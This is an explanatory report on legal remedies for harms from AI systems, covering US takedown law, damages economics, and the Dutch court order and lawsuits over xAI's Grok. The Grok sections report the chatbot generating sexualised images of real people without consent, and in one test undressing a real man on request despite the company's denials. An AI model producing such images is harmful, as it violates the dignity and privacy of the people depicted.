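# Which legal remedies reach the harms caused by AI systems

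## What legal remedies are and how to judge whether they work

A legal remedy is what a court or regulator can order once someone has shown a wrong, or what the two sides agree on to end a case. It may be money, an order to stop, the removal of a picture, or just a ruling that the conduct broke the law. Lawyers often use "relief" as a synonym, but it helps to reserve that word for what the injured person ends up with, such as a payment, a correction, a new decision, or an end to the conduct. A court can grant a large remedy that brings little relief, for instance when the defendant never pays.

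AI systems complicate legal remedies because one system can affect thousands of people, and because several parties may share a role in the harm, including the developer that builds the system and the deployer that uses it on people. In a medical example from *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026), Meta releases a model, a health-care company adapts it, a hospital licenses the result, and a clinician uses it on a patient who comes to harm. Depending on the rules, any of the four could be liable. Much of the law on liability for AI harms is American, and many of the lawsuits were still undecided in early December 2026.

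### What each remedy would give one person

Ruth, a hypothetical schoolteacher, discovers that someone has used an AI app to turn a photograph of her into a sexual image, which is now circulating on a social network. She spends $4,000 on therapy and loses $6,000 in pay. The remedies she could get would depend on where she lives and what law she sues under, and different remedies would leave her in very different positions.

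A court could issue a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to pay or do anything. Ruth would get only an official finding that the app's maker wronged her. Under the U.S. Code's *Declaratory Judgments* chapter, a federal court can make such a ruling "whether or not further relief is or could be sought". It can add further relief later, after notice and a hearing, so a declaration is sometimes a first step. A declaration is harder to enforce than an injunction. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch*, which concerns suits against federal agencies, explains that a court can hold an official in contempt for disobeying an injunction but not for disobeying a declaration.

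An injunction orders the defendant to do something or to stop, and it is the fastest remedy a court has. In an emergency, a U.S. federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order of up to 14 days without first notifying the other side, according to the guide to civil cases on the federal courts' website. A preliminary injunction requires notice and can last until trial, and a permanent one follows if the plaintiff wins. For Ruth, an injunction might require the app's maker to block images of her. A broader one might require it to switch off the feature for everybody, which would protect people who never sued. Some courts add a penalty payment for each day the defendant disobeys, often up to a cap. The Dutch order against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, included a daily penalty.

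Courts can also award money. Compensatory damages compensate for a proven loss. Ruth's would cover her $10,000 in bills and lost pay, plus a sum for distress that a jury has to estimate. Suppose they total $50,000. Courts can add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct and deter others. The US Supreme Court has set a rough limit on these of ten times the compensatory award, which would be about $500,000 for Ruth. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) argues that this limit is arbitrary.

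With statutory damages, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove how much she lost, because a law fixes the sum, or a range, for each violation. In copyright law, for example, a winning plaintiff may choose them without showing any actual harm. A briefing from the law firm Jones Day, *Emerging Issues in Statutory Damages*, lists about a dozen federal statutes that offer them and notes that the total grows quickly when many people's claims are combined in one case. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books shows how large combined copyright claims can become.

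Ruth probably first wants the image to disappear. A takedown duty requires a platform to remove specified content after a valid request. It does not compensate her or affect the app that made the image.

Regulators have remedies of their own. A civil penalty is a fine that goes to the state, so Ruth would receive none of it. A consent order is a settlement that binds the company and that the regulator can enforce. It may require design changes, outside audits, refunds or model deletion (also called "algorithmic disgorgement"), which means destroying a model built from unlawfully obtained data. In the United States, many such orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC explained in its 2024 report on refunds that it tries to return money to people who lost it. Under most of its court orders, money that is left over, or is too little for meaningful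 refunds, goes to the US Treasury. Ruth never bought anything from the app, so a refund program might pay the app's subscribers but not her.

### Testing for relief

The first test of a remedy is what arrived, how fast, and for what share of the victims.

It can be hard to find out what a remedy delivered. Most civil cases end before trial, many by settlement, and U.S. Courts notes that the terms and the sum often stay private. An announced fine or verdict is also only a claim on the defendant's money until the defendant pays.

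Speed matters because victims bear the loss until they are compensated. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, contrast prevention, which developers pay for at the outset and usually pass on to customers, with legal responses after the harm, where victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* reports that federal civil cases that ended at trial in the year to September 30, 2025 had taken a median of 30.7 months from filing. Only 1,462 of the 355,243 cases closed that year ended at trial, about 0.4 percent, or 0.7 percent excluding one Florida district that skews the share because it closed 148,428 cases. U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* for June 30, 2026 lists 125,478 pending civil cases more than three years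 old, or 26.2 percent.

Headlines tend to leave out the share of harmed people who receive anything. In a class action, one suit on behalf of many people with the same complaint, members often get money only if they file a claim. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 consumer settlements and found a median claims rate of 9 percent and a weighted mean of 4 percent, according to *Take Notice*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. Bloomberg Law's *Surprising Results From FTC Study of Class Settlement Claims Response Rates* adds that people cashed 55 percent of the checks sent without a claim form, and 77 percent where they had to file first. The 77 percent covers only people who filed, which at the median rate is about 7 percent of the class. On these rough numbers, automatic payment reaches around eight times as many people.

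### Testing for incentives

The second test is whether the company changed what it builds or sells, and whether the remedy was the likely cause.

A company can fully comply with an order without changing its product. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nearly 100 past remedies, including FTC consent orders and public health settlements. It observed that employee training requirements appear throughout FTC orders, although nobody has shown that training improves design. Other terms change the product directly. One settlement required Epic Games, a video game company, to turn off voice and text chat by default for children. Changing a default can have a strong effect because most users keep the default setting.

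Chapman and colleagues conclude from the history of tobacco, drug and e-cigarette litigation that money alone rarely changes conduct, and that lasting change usually takes both damages and court-ordered changes. They did not make a controlled comparison, and one of the three organizations behind the work, Tech Justice Law, represents plaintiffs suing chatbot companies. Still, the pattern holds across quite different industries.

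The harder part of the test is showing that the remedy caused the change. A company may drop a feature because of a court order, press coverage, an impending ban, or high running costs. These causes also affect one another. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* reports that internal documents revealed in a lawsuit can prompt settlements and force lawmakers to respond. A suit may therefore change an industry without a court order.

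Comparisons can help show whether a remedy caused a change. If the change came before the ruling, the ruling did not cause it, though fear of the lawsuit might have. If a company changed its product only in the country where the court sits, the order is a likely cause. If competitors that faced no order made the same change in the same month, something else probably caused it. A remedy's effect also depends on whom it binds. An order against a hospital or a landlord may end one use of a system while the developer goes on selling it to others.

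### When causing harm still pays

The economics behind the incentives test fits on one line. A firm loses by causing harm only if

(chance of having to pay) × (amount) > gain from the conduct.

In an invented example, a firm adds a feature that earns it $5 million and costs 10,000 people $1,000 each. The total harm is $10 million, twice the firm's gain.

| What the firm faces | Chance of paying | Amount | Expected cost |
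|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the victims sue, and all win | Certain | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Regulator's fine | 50% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Class action, $1,000 each | 40% | $10 million | $4 million |
| Class action, $2,000 each | 40% | $20 million | $8 million |

Only the last of these makes the feature lose money. The fine and the smaller class action together come to $4.5 million, so the firm still profits. If the firm has a 40 percent chance of having to pay, it breaks even at an award of $1,250 a person, which is more than each victim lost.

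This calculation explains why economists defend punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra money makes up for the times the wrongdoer escapes, so total damages should equal the loss divided by the chance of paying. With a 40 percent chance, damages of $2,500 a person bring the firm's expected bill up to the full $10 million of harm.

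If only 1 percent of victims sue, the same rule would call for $100,000 for each $1,000 loss, of which $99,000 is punitive. The Supreme Court's rough ceiling would limit the punitive part to $10,000. The 100 winners could then collect at most about $1.1 million in total, including compensation, and the feature would still be profitable. A cap of ten times compensation can make up for the cases in which the firm escapes liability only when its chance of paying is at least one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Calandrillo objects on these grounds that the ceiling makes no economic sense. He would award punitive damages wherever a wrongdoer might escape liability, even if the conduct was not egregious, whereas courts look mainly at how reprehensible the conduct was.

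The formula leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and delay, and it treats the firm as a single calculating person. Polinsky and Shavell themselves warn that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on shareholders and customers rather than on the employees at fault. Chapman and colleagues object that large companies can easily absorb such payments out of their profits. Under the formula, a firm's wealth should not matter, since even a very rich firm gains nothing from a feature that costs more than it earns. If money has failed to change rich companies, then either the sums were too small for the gains or managers do not reason this way. The first explanation would call for larger awards and the second for injunctions.

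### What stops a case before any remedy

Most of the practical problems are with the first term of the formula, the chance of having to pay. Cost alone keeps many people out of court. Wilf-Townsend points out that a valid $100,000 claim is worth bringing if litigation costs $30,000, but not if it costs $200,000. Claims about algorithms tend to cost closer to $200,000, because plaintiffs may need expert witnesses, technical testing and documents from vendors who want to keep their systems secret. At that cost, it makes no financial sense to sue alone over $1,000.

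A plaintiff in a US federal court also needs standing, which means she must show a connection to the conduct and a harm from it. She must then prove that the conduct caused the harm. This is especially difficult for psychological harm because many things affect a person's state of mind and, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, the company often controls the data that would show the cause.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post, so the social network that carried Ruth's image could invoke it. How far it covers words or pictures generated by a company's own AI is disputed. For years Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech ended many suits against social media companies early. Chapman and colleagues found that by May 2026 courts were increasingly letting claims against social media and chatbot companies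 go on to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and to trial.

A court also needs jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. A foreign firm with no office or assets in the country may ignore both the case and the judgment.

Contracts can also block a remedy. An arbitration clause in the terms of service sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and a forum clause sets which court may hear them, typically one convenient for the company. American courts now enforce arbitration clauses that waive class actions, which are the only affordable route for small claims. These clauses bind users who accepted the terms, but they would probably not bind Ruth, who never used the app.

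Finally, some laws give injured people no right to sue, known as a private right of action, and leave enforcement to officials. If the officials do nothing, victims cannot bring a claim under that law themselves. Wilf-Townsend calls the private right of action one of the most contested points in state AI bills.

### Individual claims and mass harm

Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI*, see a deeper problem than any of these obstacles. They argue that private law assumes an individual claimant and a payment that puts the wrong right. AI strains both assumptions, since a single act can affect a great many people and money cannot cure every injury. They want the law to take a social perspective and make more use of non-monetary measures. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* (2025) argues that AI governance has concentrated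 on preventing harm and needs better ways to put right the harm that has already happened.

Class actions already address the first half of the complaint, and Wilf-Townsend thinks they could do more than save costs. For example, statistics might show that a content-moderation algorithm discriminated against Black creators as a group even though no single creator could prove that it had treated them worse. Individual suits would all fail, but a law that recognized group harm could still provide a remedy.

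AI can make class actions easier or harder. When one program replaces hundreds of managers, everyone it rejects has a complaint in common, which makes it easier to sue as a class. When a chatbot replaces a web page that gave every customer the same text, each customer has a different conversation, and a court may decide that their claims are too different to be heard together.

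## The Take It Down Act and the 48-hour removal of sexual images

Since May 19, 2026, US law has given Ruth, the schoolteacher in the example above, a way to demand that the social network remove the image of her. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal part took effect when President Trump signed the law on May 19, 2025, and platforms had a year from then to prepare for the removal duty.

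### The crime of publishing

The Act's criminal offence covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images that were made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent, and either intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. The offence does not cover images that are a matter of public concern, or anything the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

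The Act makes it a crime to publish these images, but not to make one and keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the Act does not define "publish", and that a court could decide that sending an image to one person by email or direct message is not publishing.

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the Department of Justice. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. A court sentenced him to 15 years that September, as Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that term is probably for the other crimes, because the Act's maximum sentences are low.

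By July 2026 the Justice Department had won three cases involving manipulated sexual images, all against men who had targeted several women. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) takes that count from a review by the news site Court Watch, which doubted that the law would work as well against a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a single image. Ruth's case may well be like that.

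The Act requires courts to order convicted offenders to repay their victims' full losses, including therapy and lost income, under an existing federal restitution rule. Ruth could recover her $10,000 this way, but only if prosecutors find and convict the offender and he can pay.

### What a platform must do

Ruth's request to the social network must be in writing and contain four things:

- her signature, or that of someone authorised to act for her;
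- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, with any relevant information that supports this;
- contact details.

Ruth does not need a lawyer, and the FTC has told platforms that she does not need an account either. Once the platform receives her request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". She does not have to report each copy. The Act does not say what counts as reasonable efforts, and *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists this among the open questions.

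The duty applies to "covered platforms", which are websites, apps and online services that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for what users post, or that publish nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Broadband providers and email are exempt. So are sites that consist mainly of material the operator has chosen, such as a newspaper site with a comment section. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, read the definition as applying to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else could still run a covered platform.

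The removal duty seems to cover AI-made images, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The FTC enforces the law on that basis. However, the Congressional Research Service explains that a court could decide Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty, because the criminal part names them separately while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions".

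A platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignores 1,000 requests risks about $53 million. Even a one percent chance of paying the maximum would make each ignored request cost about $530 on average, probably far more than a moderator's review. The penalty should therefore be large enough to change a big platform's behaviour, if the FTC is willing to bring cases.

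### Enforcement so far

The FTC began by sending letters in the week before the deadline, in which its chairman reminded 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, of their obligations. On May 19, the agency also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them (FTC, 2026).

A day later, the FTC sent warnings to 12 "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) notes that the agency did not name them publicly. The FTC told each service that staff had reason to believe it was a covered platform and had failed to comply, for instance by offering no way to request removal. It gave them 48 hours to contact the agency about a plan to comply, and added that the letter was not a formal finding of a violation.

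The most recent public step appears to be the FTC's consumer notice of September 23, 2026, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*. As of early December, the agency does not seem to have announced a complaint against any platform, a penalty, or figures on how many images platforms have removed. It said in May that it was investigating violations, and such cases can easily take more than six months to prepare.

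If the FTC sues, a platform may invoke Section 230 to have the case dismissed. The Act's removal rules do not mention Section 230. The FTC could argue that Congress implicitly made an exception, but the Congressional Research Service treats this as a question for the courts.

There is better evidence that platforms changed their reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports three checks of 16 apps and platforms between May 12 and May 19. By the deadline, the journalists found some way to report such images on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had an option that named the Act, and Roblox said it would provide a removal tool from May 19. The law probably caused these changes, given their timing, although Meta said it had already complied for several months. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account.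 The journalists checked only the forms, not whether platforms removed images after receiving reports.

### What happened before the law

X already had a policy against nonconsensual nudity, including sexual deepfakes, before any federal law required it to remove such images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether X applied the policy. They used AI to create nude images of five fictional women, checked that the faces matched no real person, and posted each image from ten new accounts, 50 posts in all.

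They reported 25 of the posts under X's own policy and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. The messages were similar, except that the copyright reports included some legal wording that the form required, and in them the sender claimed to own the photo rather than to be the woman in it.

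| | Copyright reports | Reports under X's nudity policy |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Accounts that posted them | All 5 temporarily suspended | No action against any of the 5 |

This was a small test of one platform, and each post drew only about eight views, so X might have reacted differently to an image that was spreading. The copyright reports also went in a week later than the others. But both groups contained the same five pictures, and these details seem unlikely to explain a gap of 25 to zero.

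Copyright is a poor tool for victims, however. It normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so Ruth could use it only if she had taken the original herself. A copyright report also requires her full name and street address, and X passes these on to the person who posted the image.

The Act sets a legal deadline for responding to the kind of report that X ignored. Qiwei Li, the study's lead author, concluded that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). But copyright law and the Act are enforced differently. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its legal protection, and the copyright owner can then sue it, often for statutory damages. A platform that ignores Ruth's report faces enforcement only by the FTC. The audit is therefore strong evidence that X responds to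 legal threats in general, but weaker evidence that it will respond to this one. Repeating the audit under the new law would show how much this difference matters.

### What the removal duty leaves out

The 48 hours start when the platform receives the request, so Ruth must first find the image. Li and colleagues cite research finding that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. A platform could meet the deadline and still remove the image after most of its audience had seen it.

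The duty to remove copies is an improvement, because in the audit's preliminary tests, reporting one copy of an image left the others up, even on the same account. But the Act covers only identical copies. If someone crops the picture, or runs Ruth's photograph through the app again, the platform has no duty to look for the new version, and she has to file another request. She also has to file separately with every other site that hosts it. The FTC encourages but does not require platforms to use hashing, which gives each image a digital fingerprint so that software can block repeat uploads, and to share the fingerprints with other platforms. Li told Hindi that survivors still have to search for the images, document them, submit reports and start over when the content reappears on a new site. They also cannot report images hidden from them, such as those in private groups.

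The removal duty does not stop an app from making more images. A nudify service could answer the FTC's specific complaint by adding a removal form and keep selling its product. Many people do not use a commercial service. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on the anonymous forum 4chan. Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, produced 42.7 percent of the images, and the open video model Wan produced 66.5 percent of the videos. People can run such models on their own computers, where there is no company for the FTC to write to.

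The share of targets who are not celebrities has also risen, from 4.7 percent in earlier studies to 55.8 percent in this one. Some of the increase may come from studying a different site, but it fits the worry that people now use these tools mainly to harass others they know. Minnesota has responded by banning nudification technology, a ban xAI is challenging in court (Masnick, 2026), and the EU has also adopted a ban.

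The Act's platform provisions give Ruth no compensation and no right to sue a platform that ignores her removal request. She can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of the Act expect platforms to remove too much. A platform that leaves up a nonconsensual image risks a penalty of up to $53,088, while the Act protects it from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She fears false requests aimed at trans people, at sex workers whose material is consensual, and at political speech that the administration dislikes. She also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

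The Act's wording supports part of this worry. The criminal offence exempts adult images that are a matter of public concern or that the person shown chose to expose commercially, but the removal duty has neither exemption. The Act also gives users no right to contest the removal of a lawful post, whereas copyright law lets them send a counter-notice.

Supporters reply that platforms had years to act on their own and did not. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*, Senator Ted Cruz, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, argues that large technology companies can no longer ignore such material, and the audit of X supports the complaint that they have ignored it. The Act also contains some protection against abuse. A request needs a signature and a good-faith statement, and the platform's immunity covers only removals based on facts that make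 an unlawful publication "apparent". A platform may therefore refuse an obviously false request, but it has no strong reason to spend time checking a doubtful one.

Court decisions help the Act's supporters defend its criminal ban more than its removal requirement. The Congressional Research Service found that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing such images, most of them under the strictest constitutional test. Those laws did not include a removal process like the Act's.

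There seem to be no public figures on how many false requests people send or how many succeed, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is. The FTC recommends that platforms give each request an identifying number, so the records should exist. A right to appeal after removal would answer much of the objection without delaying help to victims.

### Suing the person who shared the image

Congress had already passed a law in 2022 that lets victims sue anyone who discloses their intimate images without consent. A victim can ask a federal court for money or an injunction, and she can choose liquidated damages of $150,000, a fixed sum that works much like statutory damages. For Ruth, that would be three times the $50,000 her losses and distress might otherwise be worth.

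The 2022 law does not mention AI-made images, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the law covers them. The Take It Down Act may have made the question harder. A court could infer from the newer act that Congress knew how to name digital forgeries and chose not to add them to the 2022 law, or conclude that a forgery was always a kind of intimate image.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan bill, would remove the doubt by letting victims sue anyone who knowingly produces or distributes a sexually explicit forgery, solicits and receives one, or possesses one with intent to distribute. According to Terms.law's *DEFIANCE Act*, victims could choose liquidated damages of $150,000, or $250,000 in aggravated cases. They would have ten years to sue. Platforms would not be liable, so the bill would not help Ruth against a social network that ignored her.

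A right to sue is also of little use to Ruth if she cannot find the person responsible. Aikey (2026), who supports the bill in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, writes that the anonymity of the people who make such images may still be a problem for survivors under it. Ruth might have to go to court just to learn who posted the images of her, and that person may not have $150,000 to pay her.

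The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, during the uproar over sexual images made with Grok (Bloomberg Law, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). Six months later it was still in the House Judiciary Committee (Riverfront Times, *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*, 2026), and there is no sign that the House has voted since. If the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

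## Court orders and fines against Grok's undressing images

Under the Take It Down Act, a victim asks a platform to remove an image after someone has published it. Another approach is to act against the tool that makes the images, which courts and regulators tried with xAI's chatbot Grok after it produced sexualised pictures far faster than anyone could report them.

### The images of January 2026

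Around December 29, 2025, Elon Musk announced that people could use Grok to edit pictures posted on X, his social network. A user could click "Edit image with Grok" on a stranger's photograph, or send a request to Grok's account, and then share the result on X. Many users asked Grok to undress the people in the pictures.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to January 8 (PPC Land, 2026). Its researchers examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted to X, judged 12,995 of them (65 percent) to be sexualised, and applied that share to the total. In the same sample, 101 images appeared to show children in a sexualised way, which scales up to about 23,000 across all 4.6 million.

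The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million estimate has very little sampling error, but "sexualised" is a broader category than nude, and a sample of images cannot show how many of the people were real or had consented. Even if only a tenth of the images showed real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

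xAI and X changed the product four times in January.

| Date | Change | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | New filters against sexualised images of children | Public outcry, and an order from India's government giving X 72 hours to respond |
| January 9 | Image generation for paying users only | Widespread condemnation |
| January 14 | Grok's account on X no longer edits real people into revealing clothing | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the UK regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation |
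| January 20 | Tighter limits worldwide on images of real people in revealing clothing | The Guardian had shown on January 16 that Grok still made videos of real women stripping to bikinis |

The dates of the first and last changes come from the companies' own lawyers. All four changes came before any court had ruled against xAI, so no court order caused them. Bad publicity clearly mattered, and the threat of losing access to whole countries probably did too. On January 14, X also announced that it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal, which suggests it was considering national laws. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February and later warned investors that inquiries into such images could cost it access to some markets, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually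 abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, did not think the January changes were enough. On February 4 it wrote to xAI and X demanding that they stop Grok from making such images, but received no reply. On February 19 it asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order, which the court granted 35 days later. The court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) sets out the case in detail.

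Offlimits did not ask for damages. Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of a group, and the requirements are lighter when the case serves the public interest and seeks no money. Offlimits therefore did not have to name any victims or show how many people it represented, and it avoided most of the obstacles that stop individual claims, including the cost of proving each person's loss. But a case of this kind cannot win compensation for any victim.

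On March 6, lawyers for the companies wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The key evidence came on March 9, after the two sides met. Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing, and Grok made it without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits also obtained images of a fictional girl who, it said, looked about 14, one of which showed her in a semi-transparent top. The judge did not decide whether those images were illegal.

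The companies replied that they had repeated the same prompts and Grok had refused them. The judge did not think this settled the matter. The companies maintained that Grok could not produce child abuse images, yet also argued that nobody could guarantee full compliance. The January safeguards covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not the separate Grok app. The companies also admitted that they had not tested prompts that mention a child's age, because making such images is illegal. Any developer would face this last problem unless lawmakers exempt testers from the ban, because the most direct way to check whether a model will create these images is to try to create them.

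For images of real people, the judge applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because a person's face is personal data and Grok processed it without consent. The GDPR also helped to establish that a Dutch court could hear the case, since xAI's European privacy policy names xAI as the company responsible for the data of people in the Netherlands. The GDPR does not cover images of invented children, because they contain nobody's data. For those, the judge relied on Dutch tort law, which prohibits conduct that violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour, and found that helping people generate child abuse images violates those standards.

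xAI also argued that its users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that an order to stop does not depend on who is liable. xAI controls what Grok can do, so xAI is the right party to prevent the harm, whether or not it would also owe damages. A plaintiff who wants money has to win the argument about responsibility, and Offlimits could leave it undecided.

The order bars xAI from using Grok to fully or partly undress people who live in the Netherlands unless they have expressly consented. It also bars xAI from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. The two companies that run X may not offer Grok on the platform while it breaks these rules, although for X's American company this ban covers only the undressing of real people. All three companies must confirm in writing how they have complied.

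It is less clear how far the order reaches outside the Netherlands. Grok cannot determine where the person in a photograph lives, so Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. The judge did not say so explicitly, but Offlimits has a good point, because if xAI blocked only Dutch users, someone in Brazil could still use Grok to undress a photo of a woman in Utrecht.

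### What disobeying would cost

Each of the three companies owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million. A company that disobeyed from the start would reach its cap after 100 days, in early July 2026, and would then owe nothing more unless a court imposed a new penalty. The three caps add up to €30 million, or about $34 million. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) reports that SpaceX has set aside more than ten times that sum for probable litigation costs across all its cases.

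Under the formula for when harm pays, a company that valued the feature at more than €30 million could keep it, pay the penalty and still profit. But the judge set the sum in an urgent case that took five weeks, and a company that openly defied the order would invite a much higher penalty. The current penalty is probably large enough to make a company fix a known gap, but too small to make it give up a product it considers important.

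There seems to be no public record of whether the companies sent Offlimits the written confirmations, appealed, or paid any penalty. Offlimits would have good reason to publicise a breach, so its silence may be weak evidence that xAI complied. The March test, seven weeks after the last of the January changes, is the latest clear demonstration that Grok could still undress a real person. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test since the ruling, though that would be the simplest way to learn whether the order worked.

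### Suing for compensation

Victims seeking compensation have had to take slower routes. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok kept producing sexualised images of her after she objected, including one based on a photograph of her at 14. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there.

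Such a forum clause does not clearly cover St. Clair's case. She had accepted the terms as a user, but other people's requests to Grok caused the harm. A court could decide that the terms cover only disputes about her own use of the service, or that they cover any claim by an account holder. The parties have to argue about where the case belongs before a court can rule on the images.

Four people who say that Grok made sexualised images of them without their consent have brought a proposed class action in federal court in San José, California. KQED (2026) reports that xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, and that the plaintiffs are fighting to keep their names out of it. Anonymity matters because a public lawsuit can lead more people to look for the images. In September 2026, a judge refused to pause or transfer at least one of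 the California class actions, so it will go ahead there.

In another proposed class action, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI reused Grok's abusive images as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If she can prove it, she would have an argument for model deletion, because removing the images from X would not remove whatever the model had learned from them.

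These plaintiffs will first have to persuade a judge to treat them as a class. Their claims suit a class action in some ways, because the same feature harmed everyone in the same few weeks and the same decisions about safeguards allowed every image. But the images differ, and so does each person's distress. A court could decide for the whole class whether xAI released a defective product, and set each person's damages later.

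Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, has brought a claim against xAI in London. UK data protection law allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and Britain has no legal shield for online services as broad as Section 230. This removes two of the problems American plaintiffs face, but one person's claim would not fix the product for anyone else.

None of these people appears to have received any money from xAI. Offlimits recovered €2,226.57 in legal costs. Any relief for the victims has come from changes to Grok, which may prevent new images but do not remove existing ones. Victims in the United States can use the 48-hour removal process for existing images.

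xAI has meanwhile gone to court against a user. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. Such a suit may deter some users, but any damages would go to xAI and not to the people in the pictures.

### Who made the image?

The American cases may depend on the wording of Section 230, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When a user uploads a photograph to X, the user is the provider and the section protects X. With Grok, the user supplies a photograph and a request, and the company's own model draws the body.

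A developer can argue that it only offers a tool, and that the user picked the victim, wrote the instruction, and decided to share the result, as someone might with ordinary photo-editing software. xAI took this position in Amsterdam and repeated it in November 2026, when a spokesperson blamed people who had broken its terms of service and worked to get around its safeguards.

Plaintiffs can reply that the user provided a lawful picture of a clothed person and the model added everything that made the result harmful. A 2008 decision about a roommate-finding website gives this reply some support. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in California, held that a service loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. xAI's best answer is that the user asked for nudity, so the unlawful part was the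 user's idea. But the user could not draw the image, and the photograph alone was not enough to make it. The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument, although no federal appeals court appears to have decided the question for AI images.

The result could also differ between xAI and X. If a user downloads a picture from the Grok app and posts it on X, X is hosting a user's post in the ordinary way. If Grok's own account publishes the picture in reply to a request, it is much harder to say that the post is someone else's.

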